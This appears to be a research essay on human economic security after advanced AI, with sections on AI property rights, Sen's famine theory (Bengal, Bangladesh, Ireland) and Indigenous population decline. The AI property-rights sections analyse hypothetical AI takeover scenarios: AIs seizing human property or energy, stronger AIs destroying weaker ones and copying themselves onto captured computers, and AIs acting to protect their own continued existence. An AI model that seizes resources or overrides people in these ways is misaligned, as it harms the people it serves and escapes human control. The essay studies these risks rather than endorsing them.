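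Song's model is more useful for showing how ownership affects access. If people value land and other unautomated goods equally, each person's share of the land's services is the average of their share of land ownership and their share of the spending power left after people buy automated goods. Someone with no land and 2 per cent of the average person's spending power can use the equivalent of 1 per cent of an average plot. If they also own an average plot, they get 51 per cent. A modest amount of land could therefore protect a poor person far better than a modest amount of money.

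### Whether AIs would leave human owners alone

A title to land is worth little if those who run the economy can ignore it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property if they held property themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Under the proposal, AIs with stable goals could earn wages, own assets and make contracts, and humans could be safe without working at all.

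The argument depends on how other owners would react to a seizure. Assadi asks why the other 49 US states do not take Alaska's wealth, worth about $1 trillion, and share it out, since they could amend the constitution and would win any war. Assadi's main answer is that other owners would realise they might be next, and would stop working and investing. The same reasoning would apply to AIs if several generations shared an economy, each more capable than the last. The oldest could expect to become obsolete as humans did, and then to depend on their savings. If they helped set a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful, they would put those savings at risk.

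As evidence of the economic damage, Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy from 1918 to 1921 of nationalising industry without compensation and requisitioning peasants' crops. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 per cent of their people. A civil war was also under way, so the policy does not account for all of this. A more serious problem with the comparison is that humans who lived entirely on rents would have no work to withhold, whereas the Bolsheviks took property from people who ran factories and grew food, and who could respond by producing less.

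Filan raised a similar objection in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to do productive things, and humans who produce nothing would be easy to distinguish from everyone else. Working AIs could agree to take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that this limit would not reassure an AI that expected to stop working one day. That is a good reply if AI progress continues and AIs care about what happens to them after they stop working. It is weaker if developers can keep upgrading old AIs, or build ones that do not mind losing their savings.

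The AIs that fear obsolescence must also be powerful enough to prevent the seizure of human property. Filan imagined an economy in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay if the best ones robbed the humans. But Filan noted the best AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors cannot do. Assadi answered that computers are easy to break, so the weaker AIs could threaten to leave nothing worth capturing. Neither thought the question was settled.

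Filan also worried that one breach would lead to others. He used the example of an AI with a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent. After the first seizure, the others would have less reason to hold back, because the trust they had been protecting would already be gone. Assadi conceded that this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

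People's treatment of animals gives some reason to doubt that fear of similar treatment by later AIs would restrain AIs. Filan pointed out that people do not spare pigs in the hope that future AIs will spare people. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about the connection, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Assadi added that animals are not part of any system of mutual restraint. Still, Filan observed that many people who work on AI risk have thought about the connection and eat meat anyway. The expected benefit of setting a good example may be too small and remote to change behaviour.

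Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI, or a group that can act as one, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy, because nobody else's confidence would then matter. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Assadi told Filan that the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement is perhaps 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs have property rights, and maybe twice that if they do not. Assadi regards the removal of the Cherokee as irrational even from the United States' own point of view, and the destruction of the Tasmanians as a clash between societies with no shared law.

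Even if the argument is right, it mainly rules out total expropriation. Assadi accepts that taking part of a group's property can be economically rational. Losing half of everything would leave a billionaire rich, but someone whose assets only just paid for food would go hungry.

Others doubt that current property rights would survive such a change. The online essay *On Owning Galaxies* says that believing people will one day trade shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies shows a lack of imagination about the future. A reply to the essay argues that something like property rights could survive, as one of many possible scenarios. If AIs follow the instructions their developers intended, as current ones broadly do, they would not necessarily redistribute all wealth, so existing claims could last, which would also preserve existing inequality.

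### Safety through trade

A different argument for AI property rights depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that if AIs have no legal rights, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would let the two sides trade, and the value of future trade would give both a reason not to attack.

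Suppose that seizing everything humans own is worth 1,000 to an AI, once, and that each round of trade with humans is worth 10. A patient AI gains more by trading than by seizing if it expects more than 100 rounds. But if trade becomes worth nothing, seizing is better no matter how many rounds it expects. Salib and Goldstein say that if humans have nothing to offer, rights will not protect them, and the AIs' best strategy will be to take human resources. Humans could sell land or minerals, but only until AIs had bought whatever they could use better.

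Whether trade lasts therefore depends on which resource limits the AIs. If they are short of computer chips, they have reason to hire humans for jobs that would otherwise use computing time, because people do not need chips to live. If they are short of energy, feeding people uses energy the AIs want for themselves. Because the AIs would also do the work more efficiently than people, Salib and Goldstein write, the AIs would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

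This version offers little protection to people who cannot earn. A shortage of chips would protect human property mainly by keeping human labour valuable, and in that case wages might not collapse at all. If energy is scarce and labour is almost worthless, the only remaining reason to expect property to be protected is an argument like Assadi's.

### How owners fall behind without theft

Property can stop supporting people even if nobody violates their property rights. Britain's landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with much of the country's capital and great political power. Factories and railways then created new fortunes faster than farmland could, and over the next two centuries most landowning families lost their economic importance. Humans might likewise own everything when AGI arrives but only a small share of the wealth created afterward.

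Even people who own a little of everything through index funds might miss much of the growth from AI. Most index funds hold companies already listed on stock exchanges, while much of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new firms whose founders keep most of the shares. Some of those firms may never need to offer a stake to ordinary savers or other outside investors, because after the point that Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, the income of machines and their owners can fund automation.

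Small losses of share add up, but the owners can still grow richer. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent in each round of investment, and newcomers gain 1 per cent of the original owners' share each time. After 69 rounds, the original owners hold half of all wealth, but the economy is about 720 times larger, so they are about 360 times richer than at the start. Losing share leads to hunger only if the owners' wealth grows more slowly than the price of something they need.

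Passive owners are also easy to cheat. A person with a few shares cannot check whether a company's managers are paying out what they owe, and checking would be even harder if the managers were AIs that worked much faster than any auditor. Convincing forgeries could make it hard to prove who owned what. People who contribute nothing to the economy may also have little influence over how heavily the state taxes their land.

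Assadi's argument addresses some of these threats better than others. AIs with savings would want honest records and working courts, so they would have reason to punish large frauds, though perhaps not to spend much protecting someone's last hundred dollars. They might oppose high property taxes if they had to pay them too. But an AI that fears expropriation has no reason to object when humans' share of wealth shrinks through ordinary competition, because competition does not threaten anyone's title. Humans' property can therefore stay secure while their share is diluted. Many of Britain's landowners kept their estates and lived comfortably as their importance declined.

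The world's poor would start from a much weaker position. According to the World Inequality Lab, the wealth of the poorest half has grown by about 3.4 per cent a year over the past three decades, against 8 per cent for billionaires. At those rates, the poorest half's wealth nearly triples in 30 years, while billionaires' wealth grows tenfold. Much of the poorest half's gain presumably came from saving part of their wages, which they could not do if wages collapsed.

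Without wages or help, people with too little property would have to sell some of it every year to buy food, and would then earn less from it the next year. Someone who started with $7,550, earned a high return of 10 per cent a year and spent $1,560 a year on food would run out in about seven years. At the same return, they would need $15,600 to buy that food without selling anything, and UBS finds that two-fifths of adults have less than $10,000. Later growth could not help people who had already sold everything, so when the economy grows matters as much as how large it eventually becomes.

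## What famine research shows about starving amid plenty

People have starved in places that had enough food to feed them. These famines are precedents for the fourth link in the chain of decline through neglect, in which necessities exist but people cannot get them. They show who loses access to food first and how quickly, although every famine so far has struck an economy that still needed human labour.

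### How people lose access to food

Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, challenged the common belief that famines happen because there is too little food. His alternative starts with a person's endowment, which is everything they own, including their ability to work. An "exchange entitlement mapping" then gives all the bundles of goods they could legally get with that endowment by trading it, producing something with it or claiming state benefits. In the simplest case, where everything trades at fixed prices, the mapping is

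E(x) = {y : p·y ≤ p·x}

x is a person's endowment, p is the list of prices, and E(x) is the set of all bundles y that cost no more than the endowment is worth. F is the set of bundles that contain enough food. If no bundle is in both E(x) and F, the person will starve unless someone gives them food.

This can happen because the endowment shrinks, as when a family sells its land. It can also happen to people who still own everything they had, if they lose their jobs, their pay falls, food prices rise or the state cuts their benefits.

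The most food a worker with only labour to sell can buy is the number of days they can find work, times the daily wage, divided by the price of food. Suppose a labourer works 25 days a month for 4 rupees a day, and rice costs 1 rupee a kilogram. The month's pay buys 100 kilograms, and the family needs 60. If the wage halves and the price of rice doubles, the same work buys 25 × 2 ÷ 2 = 25 kilograms. That is less than half of what the family needs, even if the harvest hasn't shrunk. A neighbouring sharecropper, who farms someone else's land and keeps 80 kilograms of rice a month as payment, can still eat.

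Sen points out that general equilibrium theory, the standard mathematical account of how markets fit together, typically avoids this problem by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. A peasant with enough land can do that, but landless labourers and most people in modern cities cannot. Sen thought a society was especially vulnerable when it had many wage workers but did not yet have social security. He argued that without benefits, the unemployment in Britain and America around 1980 would have caused widespread starvation, even though both countries were rich on average.

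The theory assumes that people respect property law, so it leaves out looting and armed seizure. Under that assumption, Sen argued, people can starve without anyone breaking the law. In Bengal in 1943, people died in front of well-stocked food shops, which the state protected, because they had no legal claim to the food.

### Bengal, 1943

Bengal was a province of British India when Japan conquered neighbouring Burma in 1942 and cut off Burmese rice exports. That October a cyclone struck Bengal, followed by heavy rain and a fungal disease. The winter rice crop, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of Bengal's rice, was 17 per cent below the average of the previous four years.

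Sen estimated the supply for 1943 by adding that crop to the year's two smaller crops and net imports. The total was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years and 13 per cent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

The price of rice nevertheless rose from 13 or 14 rupees per maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees the following August. The government was printing money to pay for the war, which gave soldiers, builders and factory workers more to spend. Farmers and traders held back rice because they expected to sell it later for more. Indian provinces had also banned grain exports, so merchants could not bring in cheaper rice from the rest of the country.

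Farm wages did not keep up with the price of rice. In Birbhum district, an unskilled male labourer's daily pay rose 35 per cent between December 1941 and May 1943, while the local price of rice rose more than fivefold. A day's pay then bought about a quarter as much rice as before. A barber's fee for a haircut bought less than a fifth as much, because hungry villagers stopped paying for services they could do without.

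A survey of five villages in the Faridpur district found that the famine wiped out 40 per cent of farm labourers' families, against 6 per cent of peasant and sharecropper families. The official inquiry put total deaths at about 1.5 million. Sen found that the inquiry's own method gave about 3 million, and some contemporary critics preferred 3 to 4 million.

Most of Calcutta's usual residents had enough to eat. From August 1942 the government helped employers supply cheap food to their workers, and these schemes, with similar ones for public employees, eventually covered more than a million workers and their dependants. Officials considered feeding the city's industrial area a wartime obligation. These workers had economic leverage because the war effort needed their labour, while farm labourers had very little leverage because there were so many of them. At the end of 1943, after many farm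 labourers had died or left in search of food, those who remained brought in the largest rice crop in Bengal's history.

The authorities did too little for people outside these schemes. They never formally declared a famine, which would have obliged them to organise relief, and the governor of Bengal explained that they lacked the food for the prescribed rations. By October at least 100,000 starving and sick people from the countryside were in Calcutta, and the government passed an ordinance to remove them. That month the minister responsible for India acknowledged the famine in Parliament, nearly ten months after the first reports of hunger marches. Sen, who later argued that functioning democracies do not have famines, attributes much of the delay to the way officials habitually compared total food supply with total need. They estimated the supply roughly correctly but did not see that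 millions of people could no longer afford food.

### Was there really enough rice?

The food economist Peter Bowbrick rejects this account. In *The causes of famine*, he argues that Sen relied on inaccurate statistics and misreported his sources, and that governments that followed his diagnosis would choose the wrong remedies. According to *Amartya Sen, the Bengal Famine and the Nobel Prize*, the crop figures were forecasts by people who had not seen the crop, and officials later adjusted them for bureaucratic convenience. A plant scientist who was in Bengal at the time reported that disease destroyed up to 90 per cent of some rice varieties.

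Bowbrick also argues, in *How Sen's Theory Can Cause Famines*, that no group could have eaten enough extra food to leave millions of others starving. This objection does not depend on any particular crop estimate. If the protected workers of Calcutta and their families had numbered 4 million, and had eaten all the rice that 6 million villagers normally ate on top of their own, each of them would have had to eat two and a half times as much as usual.

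Some of the extra rice could have sat in storage instead of being eaten. Sen reports that farmers and traders sold much less of the winter harvest than usual. But nobody recorded how much rice Bengal had in stock, so nobody can check whether hoarding was large enough to explain the famine. Sen knew the crop figures were suspect and repeated the calculation with the official inquiry's corrected figures, which still put supply higher in 1943 than in 1941. But correcting a bad forecast may not make it reliable, and Bowbrick's arithmetic makes it likely that Bengal was shorter of rice than Sen believed.

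Even a large local shortage would not explain why labourers died and landowners mostly did not, or why so little food came from elsewhere. India asked London for ships to import an additional 600,000 tons of wheat, enough to give more than 3 million people half a kilogram a day for a year. In January 1943 London refused most of the request. *the causes of bengal famine* (2015) quotes the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, who puts more blame on the lack of political will to divert food from the war effort than on speculation. Sen agreed that a government needs a large supply of food to end a famine, whatever caused it. Whether or not Bengal had enough rice, the British Empire could have sent more food but gave priority to other uses of its ships.

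### Bangladesh, 1974

Sen's case is stronger for Bangladesh, where there are fewer deaths to explain and the district crop records agree with the national ones. Floods hit the country repeatedly between June and September 1974, and the price of rice rose by 78 per cent from July to October. Yet Sen found that more food was available per person in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Rice production had risen by 22 per cent in Mymensingh, 17 per cent in Rangpur and 10 per cent in Sylhet, the three districts investigators classed as famine areas. It had fallen in only two other districts.

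The floods destroyed jobs before they reduced the food supply. They came when farms normally needed the most workers, and they damaged a winter crop that nobody would have eaten until the end of the year. Between June and October, the amount of rice a labourer could buy with a day's wage fell by 42 per cent nationally, by 58 per cent in Rangpur and Sylhet, and by about 70 per cent in Mymensingh. Many labourers also had fewer days of work.

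People probably paid more for rice in the summer partly because they expected a shortage in the winter. Sen's calculation makes 1974 the best year of its period, but it includes the previous winter's crop. Replacing that crop with the damaged one that followed makes 1974 one of the worst years. So the famine had some connection to food production, but people starved months before the lost crop was due.

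The famine mostly hit people with little or no land. Rural households with less than half an acre were about 165 times as likely to go to relief kitchens as those with five acres or more. The table compares occupations in the two famines. The Bengal figures cover families that became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, and the Bangladesh figures cover deaths in a group of villages over three famine months.

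| Occupation | Bengal: families made destitute | Bangladesh: deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% | Not given |
| Transport | 6.0% | 100 |
| Wage labour (in Bengal, farm labour only) | 4.6% | 88 |
| Trade | 2.2% | 53 |
| Farming (in Bengal, peasants and sharecroppers) | 1.3% | 38 |

At their height, nearly 6,000 relief kitchens fed 4.35 million people, more than 6 per cent of the population. But the rations were small, and in September and October the government imported less than a fifth as much grain as in the same months of 1973. It had run short of dollars and cancelled two orders from American companies. The United States also threatened to stop food aid unless Bangladesh ended its jute exports to Cuba, and by the time Bangladesh gave in and the aid resumed, the worst was largely over. The official death toll was 26,000. The economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose figures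 Sen cites, estimated about a million excess deaths by January 1975 and another half million over the following year.

### Disease, war and those who profit

Most famine victims do not die of hunger alone. Alex de Waal, who studied the 1984–85 famine in Darfur, Sudan, found that richer households lost about as many people as poorer ones. Deaths depended more on whether people had crowded into places with dirty water and infectious disease. Many families also chose to go hungry to keep their animals and seed for the next season. In Bengal, deaths peaked in December 1943, after starvation had eased but while cholera, malaria and smallpox were spreading.

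Sen accepted that his theory explained starvation but not epidemics, and that some people go hungry by choice. Still, de Waal's findings mean that a guaranteed food ration would not be enough to keep people alive if they lost clean water and medical care, which depend on public budgets more than food does.

War is a bigger problem for the theory, because armies steal food and block its movement, as de Waal stressed in his work on African famines. Ó Gráda finds in *Making Famine History* that war and totalitarian rule caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century than overpopulation and economic backwardness did. Many of those deaths involved force, not just neglect.

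Even Bengal's famine involved force as well as neglect. In 1942 the authorities removed boats that could carry more than ten passengers from a large part of the province, so that the Japanese army could not use them if it invaded. This disrupted fishing and river transport, and the families who depended on that work were the most likely to become destitute. The authorities had taken away their livelihoods by force before food became too expensive for them. Farm labourers are better evidence for neglect, because most of them had nothing taken from them.

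Amrita Rangasami, an Indian scholar of famine, objected that Sen concentrated on the final months of mass death and on the victims. She described famine as a long process in which some people gain what others lose. Land sales in Bangladesh in 1974 support this. Sen himself reports that, among people who sold land, those with less than an acre sold 54 per cent of what they owned, while those with at least five acres sold 11 per cent. The buyers often bought from people who had no other way to eat. Buyers like these have a reason to oppose relief, or at least no reason to hurry it.

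Stephen Devereux, who reviewed the debate two decades after Sen's book, concluded that Sen's theory paid too little attention to politics and to people's communities and states. Rubin's *The Entitlement Approach* (2009) dismissed most of another critic's objections and used Niger's 2005 famine to show that the theory could still explain a modern famine. Sen had presented it as a general framework, not as a single explanation of every famine. It is good at identifying who will lose access to food when prices or wages change, but not at predicting whether anyone will help them.

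### Ireland, 1845 to 1852

Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, the world's leading industrial power, when potato blight arrived in 1845. About 3 million of Ireland's more than 8 million people ate little except potatoes. The blight destroyed about a third of the crop in the first year and most of it in 1846. The 1847 crop was mostly healthy but small, because people had eaten many of their seed potatoes. The blight returned in 1848.

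Many Irish labourers received a patch of potato ground instead of a cash wage. When the potatoes rotted, they lost both their food and their pay, so they could not buy grain. Sen calls the loss of food that people grow for themselves a direct entitlement failure, and in Ireland this coincided with a real shortage.

Ireland continued to export food throughout the famine, which has caused lasting bitterness. Sen sees nothing unusual in such exports, because merchants send food to whoever can pay for it, and starving people cannot. But the exports were much smaller than the loss of potatoes, and in 1847 Ireland imported several times as much grain as it exported, most of it maize. A ban on exports would have helped most in the winter of 1846–47, when the potatoes were gone and most of the maize had not yet arrived.

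The British government under Robert Peel bought American maize in 1845 and sold it cheaply, and few people starved in the first year. John Russell's government, which took over in 1846, left the food trade mostly to merchants and offered the poor jobs on public works. By March 1847 about 700,000 people were building roads and breaking stones. Their pay often bought too little food for a family, and heavy work outdoors in winter exhausted people who were already weak.

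Soup kitchens were far more effective. In the summer of 1847 they fed about 3 million people a day, so the state had the means to reach nearly everyone in need. But the government had intended them as a stopgap and closed them by the autumn, although the famine lasted for several more years. It then told Irish property owners to pay for relief through local taxes, which the poorest areas could least afford. The government spent roughly £10 million on relief over the whole famine, about half of what it had agreed in the 1830s to pay slave owners as compensation for emancipation.

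The new rules also encouraged evictions. Families who occupied more than a quarter of an acre could not get relief unless they gave up the rest of their land. Landlords had to pay the local tax on their smallest tenants' holdings, so a tenant who could no longer pay rent cost them money. Police recorded the eviction of about 250,000 people between 1849 and 1854. Landlords turned much of the cleared land into pasture for cattle and sheep, which earned them more than destitute tenants did.

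Of the three famines, this one most closely matches the fear that machines will push people off the land once it has a more profitable use. But landlords went beyond outbidding their tenants and had bailiffs, police and sometimes soldiers remove families from their homes, which the law allowed. The failure to keep feeding people was neglect, but the evictions took away families' livelihoods by force.

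About a million people died and another million emigrated, according to Our World in Data's *Do famines curb population growth?* (2018). That would mean roughly one person in eight died, though Sen estimates one in five.

### Why most populations recover

Famines usually have little effect on long-run population size. The famine in China from 1959 to 1961 killed more people than any other in history. Our World in Data estimates that it killed 2 to 5 per cent of the population and prevented a similar number of births. Yet births surged as soon as it ended, death rates resumed their fall, and within a few decades its effect on the size of the population was almost invisible.

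A population that loses a tenth of its members regains its old size in just over five years if it then grows by 2 per cent a year, or in about 11 years at 1 per cent. Simulations by the demographers Susan Cotts Watkins and Jane Menken showed that famines would have had to be much more frequent and severe than the historical record suggests to hold populations down for long. In England before 1800, years of unusually high mortality from any cause, including famine, accounted for less than 5 per cent of all deaths.

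Ireland is the famous exception. By 1911 it had about half as many people as in 1841, and its population began to grow again only in the late twentieth century. Hunger caused less than half of this decline. Between 1851 and 1900 about 4.2 million people left Ireland, almost as many as died there. More people married late or never married, although married couples continued to have many children. Births exceeded deaths by the widest margin in the areas that the famine had hit hardest, which is hard to explain if the famine had led people to have smaller families.

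Our World in Data concludes that better opportunities abroad were probably a stronger reason to leave Ireland than fear of another famine. Emigration had begun before the blight and continued for decades while living standards there improved. Most emigrants went to the United States and Great Britain, where employers wanted their labour. Ireland's population shrank because its people could earn more elsewhere, which is almost the opposite of having no economic value anywhere.

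Permanent decline would take generations, and none of these famines lasted that long. If deaths exceeded births by 2 per cent of the population every year, the world's population would halve in about 35 years and fall to a million in about 450. If survivors regained access to food and wanted children, a single decade could undo much of the damage.

### What carries over to an automated economy

Rapid growth can cause hunger. Sen called the Bengal famine a "boom famine" because the people who gained from the war economy bid up the price of food for everyone else. An AI boom could do the same, even without reducing the amount of food, if it raised the price of land and energy faster than the incomes of people who had lost their jobs.

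Governments that watch average income, total food production or even the overall poverty rate could miss a group that is becoming desperate. In rural Bangladesh, the share of people below a calorie-based poverty line fell from 76 per cent in the late 1960s to 62 per cent in early 1975, while the share in extreme poverty rose from 25 to 41 per cent.

There might also be little time to act. In Birbhum, the amount of rice a day's wage could buy fell by almost two-thirds between January and May 1943. AI might reduce pay more gradually, but in one version of Restrepo's model pay drops all at once. A government that waited for clear evidence of hunger before setting up relief could easily be too late, as the British authorities were in Bengal.

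The form of support also matters. Sharecroppers who received rice did much better than labourers who received cash, because the cash bought less food as the price of rice rose. A universal cash allowance would fail in the same way if it did not rise with food prices. Rations, a share in farmland or an allowance tied to food prices would protect people better, as long as the state or the owners continued to honour them.

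A highly automated economy could probably feed everyone for a small part of its income, whereas Bangladesh's government struggled to pay for imported grain. But somebody still has to want to provide relief, even when it is affordable. Ireland belonged to one of the richest states of its time, and its soup kitchens closed while people still needed them.

The biggest difference is that the victims of past famines could usually sell their labour again once the crisis passed. In Birbhum a day's wage bought 24 per cent as much rice in May 1943 as in December 1941, but 65 per cent as much by January 1944, after a good harvest. In Bangladesh it bought 44 per cent as much in October 1974 as in December 1973, and 59 per cent as much two months later, by which time the government had closed its relief kitchens. If AGI made human labour permanently worthless, a good harvest would not restore people's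 wages. The kitchens in Bangladesh had to feed people for about two months, but people with no earnings or property would need support for the rest of their lives, and so would their children.

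## Population histories of dispossessed peoples

The populations of several Indigenous peoples shrank for generations after colonists arrived. In what is now the contiguous United States, the Native American population fell from about 600,000 in 1800 to 237,000 in the 1890s, according to estimates by the demographer Russell Thornton cited in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Hacker and Haines, 2006). It fell by about 1 per cent a year for almost a century. Ireland's population also shrank for generations, but mainly because people left. Among Native Americans, deaths exceeded births, as they would in the last step of decline through neglect.

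These peoples had lost most of their land and could rarely influence governments. But diseases that were new to them caused a large share of the deaths, and settlers and soldiers killed many others, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from losing their livelihoods.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Nobody counted most of these populations before they began to fall. Hacker and Haines report estimates for North America before European contact ranging from 720,000 people in the contiguous United States to 18 million on the whole continent. Most estimates for the United States lie between 2 and 7 million, which implies a loss of more than 85 per cent by 1900. Some researchers multiplied the population at its lowest point by an assumed rate of loss, so their estimates cannot be used to measure how large the loss was.

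The causes also made one another worse. Suppose an epidemic would kill 10 per cent of a well-fed population and hunger alone would kill 2 per cent, but together they kill 25 per cent. The other 13 points result from the combination, so historians can attribute them to either disease or dispossession.

Disease could destroy even a people who had kept their land. Smallpox killed about 10,000 people on the upper Missouri within a few weeks in the late 1830s, including nearly all the Mandan, who were still farming around their own villages. Hacker and Haines count at least 27 epidemics among Native Americans in the nineteenth century, 13 of them smallpox. They say most scholars consider introduced disease the overwhelming cause of the Native American population's decline.

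The table shows how fast several populations fell. The earlier figures are rough. The Scottish county of Sutherland is included for contrast, because its people mostly moved away.

| Population | Earlier figure | Later figure | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Americans, contiguous US | 600,000 (1800) | 237,000 (1890s) | 1.0% |
| Native Californians | 150,000 (1846) | 30,000 (1870) | 6.5% |
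| Māori | 80,000 (1840) | 42,000 (1896) | 1.1% |
| Native Hawaiians | 130,000 (1832) | 38,000 (1900) | 1.8% |
| Sutherland, Scotland | 25,800 (1851) | 20,200 (1911) | 0.4% |

### The slaughter of the bison

The best evidence on the loss of a livelihood comes from the Great Plains, where many Native nations relied on bison for food, clothing, shelter and tools. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a way to turn bison hides into commercial leather, and large numbers of hunters moved into the herds' range. Within about a decade the bison, which had numbered around 8 million, were almost extinct.

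*The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) compares the nations that lost the bison in this rapid slaughter with Native nations that had never relied on bison. It counts a nation as exposed only if its territory overlapped the herds' range in 1870 and anthropologists had recorded bison as one of its main foods. The Mandan lived among bison but mostly farmed, so location alone would have misclassified them.

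For the immediate effects, they used the heights of nearly 9,000 people whom the anthropologist Franz Boas and his team measured between 1889 and 1903. Childhood hunger and illness stunt growth, so height is a rough record of early living conditions. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

effect = (bison nations after − bison nations before) − (other nations after − other nations before).

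Before the slaughter, people in the bison nations were about 2.7 centimetres taller than the others. Feir and colleagues measured the effect of the slaughter as the change in this gap. They estimated that it shrank by between 2 and 3 centimetres, so the bison nations lost almost their whole advantage. This comparison is valid only if heights in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Among people born before the slaughter, they found no significant difference in trends.

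In the 1900 census, among women who reached childbearing age after the slaughter began, the share of children still alive was 10 percentage points lower in the bison nations than in the others. Among mothers born after it began, the gap was 15.5 points. Working-age men in the bison nations were about 19 points less likely to report an occupation. This part of the study compares nations at one date, so other differences between them could more easily explain the gaps, although Feir and colleagues control for many, including climate, settlement and war.

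The income gap never closed. From 1945 to 2019, average income on the reservations of former bison nations was about 25 per cent lower than on other reservations, or $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars. Differences in farmland, self-government and federal land policy do not explain the gap, but access to credit explains part of it. Where people could borrow more easily early in the collapse, they were more likely to move away or enter industries that needed capital, and their incomes later recovered more.

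All these figures understate the total damage from colonisation, because the nations in the comparison group had lost land too. They also measure hardship, not population size. *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy* (Miller, Shane and Snipp, 2024) reports that Native American mothers in 1900 had lost an average of 31 per cent of their children. At that rate, a woman who bore five children would have between three and four alive, or between two and three if mortality were 15.5 percentage points higher. Some of those children would still die young. But a population can survive such losses if births stay high, and births in the bison nations did not fall.

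Force mattered throughout. The United States did not protect the exclusive hunting rights it had promised several nations in treaties of the late 1860s. Army commanders encouraged soldiers to kill bison because they thought hunger would keep people on reservations. People there generally needed an official's permission to leave. Government food was scarce or absent, and some people ate their horses and old clothing. In 1876 Congress refused the Lakota further rations until they gave up the Black Hills. A government can gain leverage over people who depend on it for food, because it can withhold the food until they give up what they still own.

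### When small owners had to sell

Allotment, the policy that broke up the reservations, more closely resembles losing property through the market. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the US government divided tribal land into private plots, with 160 acres for the head of a family and less for single adults and children. It offered settlers the land it considered surplus. It held the plots in trust for 25 years, during which owners could not sell them, but a 1906 law let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent.

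Reformers had intended the policy to save Native Americans, but many owners could not borrow to buy tools or livestock, and some had land too poor to farm. They leased their plots, or sold them once they could. By 1934 Native Americans had lost nearly two-thirds of the land they held in 1887, and about two-thirds of them owned either no land or too little to live on.

Miller and colleagues used the 1910 census to compare women from the same tribe who received their plots at different ages. A woman who received hers at 18 had lived under the policy 17 years longer than a woman of the same age who received hers at 35. Each additional year was associated with a rise of about 0.37 percentage points in the share of a woman's children who had died. Over 17 years, that is a rise of 6.3 points from a base of 37 per cent, or about 17 per cent higher child mortality.

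Miller and colleagues also compared how many people born in the same year each tribe had in the 1900 and 1910 censuses. Tribes that went through allotment during that decade were missing about a third of the people who had been under 25 in 1900, relative to tribes that did not go through it. They interpret this as deaths. That would mean extra mortality of around 4 per cent a year, comparable to a famine, although the national count of Native Americans rose over the decade. Some of the missing people may have stopped reporting a tribe, or census takers may have recorded them differently. The estimate for children is more believable.

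The harm appears larger among people the census classed as having mixed ancestry. Officials let them sell their land sooner, and they became landless faster. The difference is not statistically significant, but it suggests that losing land was a cause. Hacker and Haines also found higher child mortality in allotted households in 1900, and lower mortality where people spoke English. The two estimated that all the policies for assimilating Native Americans together lowered child mortality by only about 4 per cent.

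Allotment involved less open force than the slaughter of the bison, although Congress imposed it without tribal consent. Every household that received a plot had legal title to it at first, but many ended up with nothing because they needed money and had little else to sell.

### Cherokee removal and the killings in California

The Cherokee farmed in the American Southeast and had a written constitution, a newspaper and treaties with the United States. In 1832 the US Supreme Court recognized their sovereignty. Six years later soldiers rounded up most of those who remained, held them in camps and sent them west to what is now Oklahoma.

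Hacker and Haines estimate that about 4,000 of 16,000 Cherokee died during removal, though nobody kept a full count. Disease in the camps, cold, exhaustion and poor food all contributed. Thornton's estimate of the net loss is higher, at 10,000, because it includes indirect losses such as children who were never born. The Choctaw lost about 15 per cent of their people during removal, and the Creeks and Seminoles lost about half through removal and war combined.

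The army had taken people's homes and crops by force. But most of the deaths served no purpose for the officials who organised the journeys, and better food, shelter and timing would have prevented many of them.

California's Native population had already declined under Spanish and Mexican rule when the United States took the territory in 1846. It then fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000 by 1870. The historian Benjamin Madley counts between about 9,500 and 16,100 killings by non-Natives from 1846 to 1873, or roughly 8 to 13 per cent of the decline. Sherburne Cook, who studied the same records earlier, estimated about 4,500. Both thought disease, hunger and displacement killed more people than direct violence.

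The killings still harmed those who survived them. Families who fled a militia lost their stores of acorns and could not return to their fishing grounds. The state paid for many of the militia expeditions, and the federal government later reimbursed much of the cost. In 1852 the US Senate rejected 18 treaties that would have reserved land for Native Californians, leaving many with no legal place to go.

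Ranchers and farmers in California wanted Native workers. An 1850 state law let settlers take custody of Native children and put adults convicted of vagrancy to work. Slavers also kidnapped children to sell. Native people's labour had value, but it gave them little leverage because they were not free to withhold it.

### Aboriginal Tasmanians and Wybalenna

Perhaps 3,000 to 7,000 Aboriginal people lived in Tasmania when the British settled there in 1803. In the 1820s sheep farmers took over their hunting grounds, and fighting spread. Most historians put Aboriginal deaths in the conflict, known as the Black War, between 600 and 900. More than 200 colonists also died. Keith Windschuttle, whose work most specialists reject, accepted only about 120 killings and blamed disease for most of the population decline. Disease probably killed many people, but colonists left few records of it before 1830.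 Settlers and sealers also abducted women, which reduced births.

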